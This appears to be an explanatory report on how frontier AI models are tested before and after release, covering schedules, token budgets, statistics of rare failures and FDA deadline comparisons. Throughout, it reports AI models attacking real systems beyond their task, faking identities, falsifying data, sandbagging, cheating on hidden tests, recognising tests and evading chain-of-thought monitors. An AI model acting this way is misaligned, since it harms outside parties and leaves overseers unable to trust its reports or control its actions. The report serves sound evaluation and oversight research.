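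According to OpenAI's system card, when the task didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project, created false identities, and made useful contributions first to gain the developers' trust. UK AISI concluded that Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models.

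The rate depends heavily on the conditions, and it fell to 2 of 500 when AISI told Astra more explicitly not to use the internet. The 12% therefore does not estimate how often Astra attacks strangers in normal use, because few users give it an extremely hard hacking task and leave the rules vague. But some people, especially testers, do work under roughly those conditions. For them, the result is a reason to state the limits clearly and not to rely on the instruction alone.

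Astra may also have known that the attack wasn't real. It often considered that possibility in its reasoning and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had good reason to think the targets were imaginary. AISI is still investigating. It notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their limits. A model willing to attack whenever it thinks it is in a simulation is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong about that.

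OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the kind of evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in and added a "honeypot", a weakly protected server that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to attack it in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. (The launch announcement gives 48% for what appears to be a version of the same test.) So Astra behaved much better than Sol when the temptation was an internal server, but worse when the temptation was the open internet. Perhaps OpenAI's training taught Astra to avoid situations similar to the July incident without teaching it the general rule. A release decision based on only one of these tests would have been badly informed.

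OpenAI also tried to estimate behaviour in ordinary work. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write the next response in 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. These tasks are much closer to normal use than AISI's scenario, so they include few of the unusual situations in which a model might do the most harm. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from counts of flags in mundane tasks, and that objection seems right. The counts are useful for comparing how two models do the same routine work, but AISI's simulation is better suited to finding out what might go wrong outside it.

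### The case for testing earlier

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that the danger from powerful AI often begins before release, which weakens the case for waiting until just before release to test. Car makers run crash tests before they sell a car because the main risk is to the people who will use it. A powerful model can harm the public before it has any customers, so METR thinks developers should treat it more like a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology, which have to be secure long before anyone uses the finished product.

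A test just before release comes too late for three routes to harm that METR describes. Thieves could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it without the developer's safeguards. Employees could use the model for their own purposes. Or the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or while staff were using it.

METR also points out that a company can end some of these risks more easily than others. If it stops using a model internally, or withdraws one that it offers online, the risk from that use ends. But the risk of theft remains for as long as the company keeps the weights. On this view, the decision to train a model deserves at least as much scrutiny as the decision to release it.

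METR was mostly predicting when it wrote this, but by July 2026 the Hugging Face break-in had provided a real example. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote on X after the break-in that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable model with bad aims to do harm during training or internal tests. Soon afterwards, agents in AISI's testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge. Dunton quotes the institute's conclusion in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that harm can now come from agents in internal research as well as from misuse of public models.

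The events of 2026 support METR's diagnosis, but testing earlier would solve only part of the problem. The Hugging Face and AISI incidents happened during tests, so running the same tests in the same environments a few months earlier might only have made the incidents happen sooner. The tests needed better isolation and a person or program watching the agents. Earlier testing doesn't stop theft of the weights either, although a developer can use it to learn how valuable the weights are to an attacker before deciding how well to protect them. METR recommends stronger security and internal monitoring alongside earlier tests.

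Astra's history is better evidence for early testing itself. OpenAI discovered the possible Critical capability about four weeks before release and used the time to strengthen its security. If it had waited for a final check, it would have kept training and using the model under weaker controls. Even so, the discovery came late by METR's standard, which is to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. On 7 August, OpenAI was already doing work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

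### Why release still matters

The main reply to METR and Hobbhahn is that release increases the number of people who can use a model and changes who they are. A developer's employees work under contract, and the developer can monitor them closely. Customers include strangers who will spend months trying to get around the safeguards and can share a successful jailbreak. METR accepts that pre-deployment tests can prevent many harms of this kind, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

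With many users, rare failures also happen regularly. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in about 0.063% of tasks. At that rate, a million tasks would produce roughly 630 flags. Outside use may be safer or more dangerous than the work in that sample, but the developer will have less control over it. OpenAI can't automatically pause some requests that come through other companies' software, because its monitoring can't connect them into one continuous task. It also acknowledges that a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes.

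If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can correct mistakes after release by tightening the filters, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and nobody can recall all the copies. Testing before publication is then the last chance to prevent a dangerous release, so it needs to cover what people could turn the model into as well as what the model does as released. One possible protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked well for openly published models of proteins, but that somebody who wanted the missing ability might be able to restore it with further training.

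Freely downloadable models also limit what a restricted release can achieve. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a downloadable model with Astra's cyber ability could appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI's restrictions would then have given defenders several valuable months to find and repair flaws.

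Theft of a model has the same result as publication, except that the developer may not know about it and may never have tested the model for public use. The irreversibility of release is therefore also a reason to protect and test a model early. METR thinks testing before release is probably necessary and objects mainly to treating an unreleased model as safe, so it and its critics disagree less than it first appears.

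### Testing at several stages

A developer that accepted both arguments would repeat its tests whenever the risk changed substantially. The release decision would still depend on the results, and so would earlier decisions.

| Stage | What to test | What the result could change |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Smaller models trained in a similar way, and the security of the training environment | Whether to start the run, reduce it or postpone it |
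| During training | Checkpoints, with quick tests at intervals and deeper ones after a jump in ability | Whether to continue, pause or tighten the isolation |
| Before internal use | Dangerous abilities, and behaviour with the company's own tools and data | Which employees and agents may use the model, and for what |
| Before public release | The final model, with and without its safeguards | Whether to release it fully, restrict it or hold it back |
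| After release | The model with new tools, further training or newly discovered jailbreaks | Whether to widen access, restrict it or withdraw the model |

OpenAI has already done some of this. During its August slowdown, it used smaller training runs to check the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards before restarting the largest run. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and a period of limited internal use after those tests.

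Running every test at every stage would take far too long. To avoid this, AISI proposed in 2024 to run quick automated tests for everything and have experts do slower work only where the quick results are surprising. Nobody yet knows how well a quick test predicts the result of a slow one. If a quick test makes a dangerous model look harmless, the experts never examine that model.

Early tests have other weaknesses. A checkpoint may lack abilities that the finished model will have, so a reassuring result may no longer hold as training continues. Developers may also be tempted to adjust the training until the model passes. If they then used the same tests at release, the scores would make the model look better than it is, so they need to keep some tests aside for the final check. Axios reports that some outside evaluators want to start during training as well. That would let independent people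 influence decisions before the developer has spent most of the money, but it would also put a powerful, unfinished model into more test environments, and AISI's incident shows that a government institute's environment can fail too. In August, OpenAI promised to give its outside testers recommended security controls for their riskier work with Astra.

The last stage is easy to neglect because the product is already on sale. AISI recommends testing again when a developer adds tools such as web search, lets customers train the model further, or learns of a new way around its safeguards. Astra may next need testing when OpenAI expands Daybreak Blue. Every group that OpenAI admits gets a version that refuses far less, so each expansion is in effect another release decision, which OpenAI can't make from tests of the standard version alone.

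## How long does an adequate test take, and what is lost when it is shortened?

Published schedules for testing a new model range from a few days to several weeks, depending on how thorough the testing is. The Frontier Model Forum described the industry's usual timings in April 2025, and AISI described its own in 2024.

| Kind of test | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Automated comparison with older models (industry) | Within days |
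| Closer test for a particular dangerous skill (industry) | A few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, longer if a result needs follow-up |
| Automated tests across many areas (AISI) | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Automated tests plus work by hand (AISI) | One to two weeks |
| Full expert probing, sometimes with a study of human users (AISI) | Several weeks |

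The adequate length depends on the model. If a model is clearly weaker than one already judged safe, the automated comparison may be enough. A model near a capability threshold needs weeks of testing. OpenAI spent about three and a half weeks gathering evidence before it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, which matches the longest schedule in the table. But both schedules predate agents that can work on one task for more than a day. A thorough test may take longer now, unless testers have automated enough of it to offset the extra time.

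The Frontier Model Forum thinks full attack simulations cost too much to repeat for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to similar models. That saves weeks on each release, but the results become less useful as models improve.

### Where the time goes

Adding computers speeds up test runs and much of the retesting. It helps less with designing the tests, getting the model to show its full ability and working out what the results mean, because those steps depend on people's judgement.

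Testers can do most of the setup before they receive the model. They build the tasks and the sandbox, decide how to score the answers, and measure how well people or older models do. AISI even reviews the method and drafts the results report in advance, so that it can start testing immediately. Settling the method early also stops testers from changing the criteria once they have seen the scores. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that testers often discover a test's flaws only when they run it, so they need some time to fix them.

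Setup also includes checking the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every route to the internet would have helped it notice sooner that some of its test environments could reach it. Software can repeat these checks before every run, but someone has to think of the routes first.

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, mostly has to wait until the testers have the model. AISI varies the prompts and settings, builds tools around the model, and may give it extra training. A program can try hundreds of prompts overnight, but it is harder to notice that an agent keeps failing for a silly reason, such as misreading a tool's output, and to think of a way around it. Elicitation is probably the easiest part of testing to cut without anyone noticing, because a poorly elicited model still produces a score. AISI asks to talk with the developer's own testers,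 who may already know which methods work. It also keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from those it scores, since otherwise the model could seem more capable than it is.

With enough sandboxes and processors, a hundred runs can take about as long as one. But a single long run is hard to speed up, because the agent often needs the result of one command before it can choose the next. Astra's attack on a web browser took 41 hours in total, even with subagents. If OpenAI had allowed only a day for that test, it would not have seen the attack succeed, however many computers it had.

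Having people read every transcript would take far longer than running the tests. At five minutes each, the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would take one person nearly six working years. Anthropic identified all its incidents the day after it began looking, so software presumably did most of the searching. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody found them until Anthropic searched in late July.

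People also have to judge what a transcript means. The browser test took 12 hours longer because OpenAI's experts noticed that Astra had first attacked a less protected version. Without spare time in the schedule, OpenAI would have had only a successful attack on the wrong target.

After a developer responds to a bad result, it needs to test again. If it has only adjusted a filter, it can repeat the safeguard tests, which are partly automated. If it has trained the model further, the training may have changed other abilities and behaviors, and many earlier results may no longer hold. A developer that keeps improving its model until the week of release must therefore either delay the release or rely on tests of an earlier version.

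AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final version. This gives testers more time, but nobody has established how similar the two models have to be. A reasonable compromise would be to run the slow tests on the proxy, repeat a sample of them on the final version, and delay the release if the results differ.

### How the computing budget changes the score

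Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent can use in a run. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the number used is a rough measure of how much computing the run takes. A low limit saves time and money, but it can end a run before the agent has had a fair chance to complete the task.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that agents scored higher on the same tasks as their token budgets increased. On its narrow cyber tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. On two public sets of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

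A low token limit affects results most on the longest tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. No model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 20-hour network attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who had stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the attack. Even AISI's limit of 100 million may have been too low, since AISI found that the model was still improving at that point.

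AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a leading model can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. These figures are rough because, according to an earlier UK AISI account, the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. The same account reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the smaller budget. Testers then need longer tasks, which someone has to design.

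Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of progress was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a developer runs one of the quick comparisons at the top of the table, giving an old and a new model the same small token budget, it may conclude that the new one is only slightly more capable and skip the slower tests that would have shown otherwise.

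More computing doesn't always help. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, found diminishing returns, with performance levelling off after a certain number of tokens in every period it examined. AISI saw the same on HealthBench, a set of health questions, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

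A tester could therefore keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a flat score can also result from the way the test is set up. It recommends reporting a model's capability across a range of budgets, along with the rules of the test, instead of a single score. AISI is trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. If that works, it could save a lot of testing time, but for now a tester who stops at a small budget can't tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

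### What a clean result rules out

Behaviour tests have a different problem, which is that a dangerous action may be rare. Suppose an agent does something dangerous with probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

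(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If the dangerous action never occurs in 300 test runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1%. If the rate were higher than that, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 cases in a million uses. Halving the number of runs doubles the upper bound. If the action occurs in one run, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

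For very small n, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n, and after a single clean run it gives an upper bound of 95% on the rate of misbehavior. This matters for expert probing because AISI says it usually tests each scenario only once. An expert can learn a great deal from one long session about how a model might be misused, but almost nothing about how often the model would misbehave if someone repeated the session.

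The formula also assumes that the testers recognise every bad run. If their monitor catches only half of them, 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a bad-run rate of up to 2%. Spending less time reading transcripts therefore weakens the result, just as running fewer tests does.

Testers with limited computing power have to choose between long runs and many runs. With 1 billion tokens, they can do 400 runs of 2.5 million tokens each, or 20 runs of 50 million. If all 400 short runs are clean, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous behavior is 0.75% per run, but the agent may never have got far enough to do anything dangerous. The 20 long runs show much better what the agent can do, but if all of them are clean, the bound is still about 14%. A developer needs both kinds of test to learn what its model can do and how it behaves, and a shorter schedule may force it to give up one of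 them.

Anthropic's figures show how many runs a rare event can require. Its review found that Claude had reached real organisations' systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of seeing at least one case in 1,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

Anthropic would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. A test of 1,000 runs would miss it 24 times out of 25.

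This calculation is only illustrative, because the six runs were not independent. Four came from one incident, in which a made-up company had the same name as a real website, and all six depended on a misunderstanding that had left the internet connection open. The average doesn't describe either kind of environment, because the risk was probably much higher in the faulty ones and close to zero in properly closed ones, where a million runs might never produce a case. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had run the test behind those four cases 100 times, the rate for that test would be 4%, and about 75 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing a case.

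The same caution applies to any set of repeated tests. If a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each and all 300 runs are clean, the 1% bound applies only to that mix of tasks. For tasks the agent hasn't seen, the evidence may be closer to that from 30 clean runs, which would only rule out rates above about 10%. Automation makes repeating tests easy, but thinking of new situations takes longer and is often more useful.

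### Evidence from drug approvals

None of this measures how much harm a shortened test causes. The nearest measured comparison comes from American drug regulation. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return tries to decide on most new drugs by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, and for others it was first 12 months and later 10. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

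*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The paper initially reported that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A serious problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, a prominent safety warning on its label.

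The FDA disputed the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's records also had errors. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near their deadlines and 5% of 226 others. An odds ratio compares the odds of a problem in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio, calculated from the rounded percentages, fell from about 5 to a little over 3.

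The FDA published its own count of the same number of drugs, and the differences were smaller:

| Later problem | Near-deadline drugs | Other drugs | Odds ratio, calculated from the counts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety | 5 of 88 (5.7%) | 6 of 226 (2.7%) | 2.2 | 0.19 |
| New boxed warning | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 19 of 226 (8.4%) | 1.4 | 0.395 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the deadline had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and neither of these is. But withdrawals are rare, so even a sample of 314 drugs included only 11, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect.

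Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with 337 drugs in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They adjusted for other possible causes, including the disease, the drug's priority and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The odds that the manufacturer would discontinue a form of the drug were 1.54 times as high, but not significantly so. The study also found that approvals piled up before deadlines. For priority drugs, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth.

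Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and accounted for more of those explanations, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had some interest in the answer, though that doesn't make the criticism wrong. One possible alternative explanation is that reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and need all the available time for difficult ones, and that these might cause more problems under any schedule.

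The drug studies give some reason to worry about decisions made just before a deadline, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of the harm. Faster approval also gets useful drugs to patients sooner.

The comparison with AI is loose. The FDA's deadline limited the time for reviewing evidence that companies had already collected, whereas an AI developer can also shorten the collection of evidence. The developer sets its own release date and can move it. But it can withdraw a model within hours if the model runs on its own servers, while a dangerous drug may already be in thousands of homes. Perhaps most relevant to AI, Carpenter and his 2012 co-authors found signs that deadlines cut into the last stage of review, when the FDA discusses the remaining risks and decides how to warn doctors and patients. Interpreting the results and retesting also come last in an AI test, so a late start or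 an early release would shorten them first.

No comparable dataset seems to exist for AI. Some testers have reported shorter testing periods, but nobody has linked the length of testing to later harm across many releases. To do that, researchers would need to know when testers received each model, which version they tested, how many runs they made and with what budget, and which problems appeared after release. They would also need an agreed definition of a serious problem, like the withdrawals and boxed warnings that drug researchers used. There are far fewer frontier models than new drugs, and they differ more from one another, so even with complete records, a clear answer might take years.

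## Does a model behave in a test as it would in use?

A thousand clean runs are good evidence about the next run of the same test, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, where the model may behave differently. The model may recognise a test and behave better, which makes it look safer than it is. It may do badly on purpose, which makes it look less capable than it is. Or it may get a high score in a way the testers didn't intend, and then the result depends on how they count that run.

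A model could behave differently in a test than in use without secretly planning to. If training rewards careful behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, the model could learn to be careful only in those situations.

### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually measure it by having a second model read the first model's chain of thought and flag any remark that the situation looks like a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

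Apollo found higher rates in GPT-6 Astra a year later, though with different tests. At one high reasoning-effort setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples contained such a remark, compared with 27.7% of samples from the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%.

These rates affect how much weight Astra's good results deserve. In one of Apollo's simulations, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a gap too large to be due to chance. Even so, according to OpenAI, Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rates of such behaviour substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment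 of another frontier model for the same reason.

A model that notices a test may still behave as it otherwise would. OpenAI therefore distinguishes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. To find oversight gaming, a monitor has to judge from the chain of thought why the model acted as it did, and OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement can't establish what caused the behaviour.

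Researchers can get closer to the cause by changing what the model believes and observing how its behavior changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately given the property they want to study. The model outputs a marker that depends strongly on whether the prompt seems to be an evaluation. When the researchers added a line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation, the marker almost disappeared. A line saying that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because someone can still test a deployed model. Telling a model that it is deployed may therefore do little to stop it from treating a prompt as a test.

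Counts of written remarks probably miss many cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI warns that metagaming may become less visible in the chain of thought as training continues. It also found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a future model remarks on being tested less often, its developer will need other evidence to tell whether the tests have become more convincing or the model has only stopped mentioning them.

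### What an agent can learn inside a sandbox

An agent can also investigate its surroundings. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and asked it to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent could connect outside the sandbox only to internal servers that gave it access to language models.

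The agent identified AISI by name from network settings and security certificates. It worked out an employee's full name from a username, and identified the institute's cloud provider and some of its hardware. It obtained a list of more than a thousand models AISI had trained further, and used their names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research. It concluded from this and what it already knew about AISI that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

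After each round, AISI removed clues, and the agent repeatedly found the same information in other ways. The experiment shows what an agent can find when asked to look, but not how often it would look unasked, and AISI describes only one agent on one platform. Still, an agent in an ordinary cyber test has good reasons to inspect the network and read configuration files, and could find some of the same clues while doing its job.

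Removing every clue may not work either. AISI points out that an empty environment itself suggests a test, since a real company's computer usually contains old files, abandoned projects and other people's messages. Testers can add these, but they have to make them consistent, and a capable agent may notice a mistake.

### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". It matters most in capability tests, where a low score can let a developer release a model with fewer protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considered several ways a model could come to sandbag in its 2026 Risk Report. A person could instruct the model to do badly, or the model could choose to, for example to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

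Sandbagging is hard to detect because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. Refusals are visible, so OpenAI could adjust for them in its biology tests of Astra by counting them all as correct. It has no similar correction for deliberate wrong answers.

Monitors that see only a model's actions have this problem, so testers also read the chain of thought for signs of intent. Astra could evade this kind of monitoring when OpenAI told it to sandbag. That doesn't mean it sandbags unasked, but it does make the absence of a warning from the monitor poor evidence that a low score is genuine. Astra can also do more work than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

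Testers can look for inconsistencies instead, such as solving hard problems but failing easier ones of the same kind. They can also give the model a little extra training and see whether its score rises implausibly fast. Either check might catch a model that sandbags clumsily, but one that lowered its scores consistently and resisted the training could pass both.

Researchers can also plant a fault in a similar model and see whether the tests find it. Developers use such evidence to argue that their tests would have revealed a serious problem if there were one. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that current capability evaluations don't strongly support such claims, and neither do auditing games, in which investigators search a model for hidden faults. One difficulty is that researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, and these may be easier to find than faults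 that arise in training.

### High scores by an unintended route

Reward hacking, by contrast, raises a model's capability score above what its ability to do the intended task would justify. METR (2026) had so much trouble with this in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't settle on a result.

METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6's "50% time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task prohibited. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected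 answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
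| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the runs with cheating. These rates would put the model's time horizon below, above and at ten hours, respectively.

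Each rule also makes a questionable assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though it may have just found a quicker way. Counting it as success assumes that finding a hidden answer takes the same ability as writing the software. Discarding the cheating runs assumes that the model cheats on tasks at random, when it seems more likely to cheat on the ones it finds hard. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The two higher estimates come from extending a curve to tasks far longer than any in the set.

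METR's usual rule seems right for deciding whether the model can do long software projects as instructed. But if the concern is what the model could do in an attack, skill at finding and exploiting bugs in a test environment matters, and counting it as failure would hide it. Counting cheating as failure, or discarding it, also works only if METR notices the cheating. Otherwise it counts as a success.

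METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other scores OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI ability. That judgement is reasonable, but METR's own test contributed little to it. METR says OpenAI's review before publication didn't change its conclusions or tone, though it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

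METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly and OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably notice more serious tendencies too. If future models misbehave much less, METR may worry more, since they may have learned to avoid detection. Better training and better concealment could produce the same fall in bad behaviour, so a developer can't rule out concealment with cleaner test results. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the difference, and they don't get that access in an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation.

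### Taking the real world for a test

A model can also mistake a real system for part of an exercise, as Claude apparently did in several of Anthropic's tests in 2026. An agent trained on thousands of simulated tasks often has good reason to guess that the next one is simulated too. If that guess is wrong, the agent may attack someone's computer, which is a more serious harm than the loss of information that may result when it mistakes a test for real use.

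A model's written belief that "this is only a test" can be an excuse as well as a mistake. Anthropic first accepted its models' written explanations that the targets were simulated, then decided that it had relied too heavily on them. It reran the model from chosen points in the record with the evidence changed. In the most worrying case, clearer evidence that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever would let it continue. Testers therefore need to check whether a model's behaviour changes when its belief does.

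The same problem affects attempts to reproduce such behaviour safely. In one of Anthropic's simulated replications, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. They might have stopped in a real environment, but the replication can't show that.

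If tests are so realistic that a model can't tell them from real use, it can't behave well only in tests, but it can also dismiss more real situations as tests. Developers need models that respect limits whether or not they think the target is real, so tests in which the model doubts the target is real are useful too.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

A test can misrepresent ordinary use even if the model never recognises that it is being tested. Many safety tests send a single request and check whether the model refuses. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that this misses harm that develops over a conversation. It warned that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). In Anthropic's example, described by Business Standard, a user asks about helping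 a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam.

Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations, and found large differences between the results. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. The rates against Anthropic's models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high single-prompt rate but the lowest conversation rate, about 8%. Someone choosing the safest model from single-prompt scores could therefore have chosen the wrong one. The differences don't come from length alone, because the conversations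 also let attackers adapt.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a smaller study that presented the same messages from a user in distress to three assistants in three ways. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they received the messages separately, 87.5% when they received them all in one prompt, and 50% in a five-turn conversation. A tester who put the whole story into one prompt would have made the assistants look much better than they were in conversation.

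Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. Anthropic fails the tested model if any response in the conversation is inappropriate. This rule is sensible for safety, but it makes longer conversations harder to pass. If each response had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a five-response conversation would fail about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). That figure isn't directly comparable with a 2% failure rate on single prompts.

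Refusal rates can mislead in any format. A model that refused every conversation about suicide would score perfectly on a refusal test but give no help to the people who most need it. Anthropic wants testers to judge whether the response was appropriate, which at scale usually means using another AI model as the judge. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such judges can overlook harmful details and favour longer answers or models from their own company. Anthropic therefore recommends checking their judgments against those of human experts.

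### Making the results more trustworthy

One remedy is to make tests look more like real work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool in which an AI model invents scenarios and tests another model in them, included changes meant to make its scenarios more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, then gave Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The average rate at which its transcripts could pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. Perhaps the model's cheating didn't depend on whether it thought the task was real, or perhaps the tasks still weren't convincing enough to affect it.

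OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its staff as a test. A judging model compared each replay with the original and picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The suspicion expressed in Astra's reasoning therefore doesn't explain its advantage, although suspicion that it didn't express still might.

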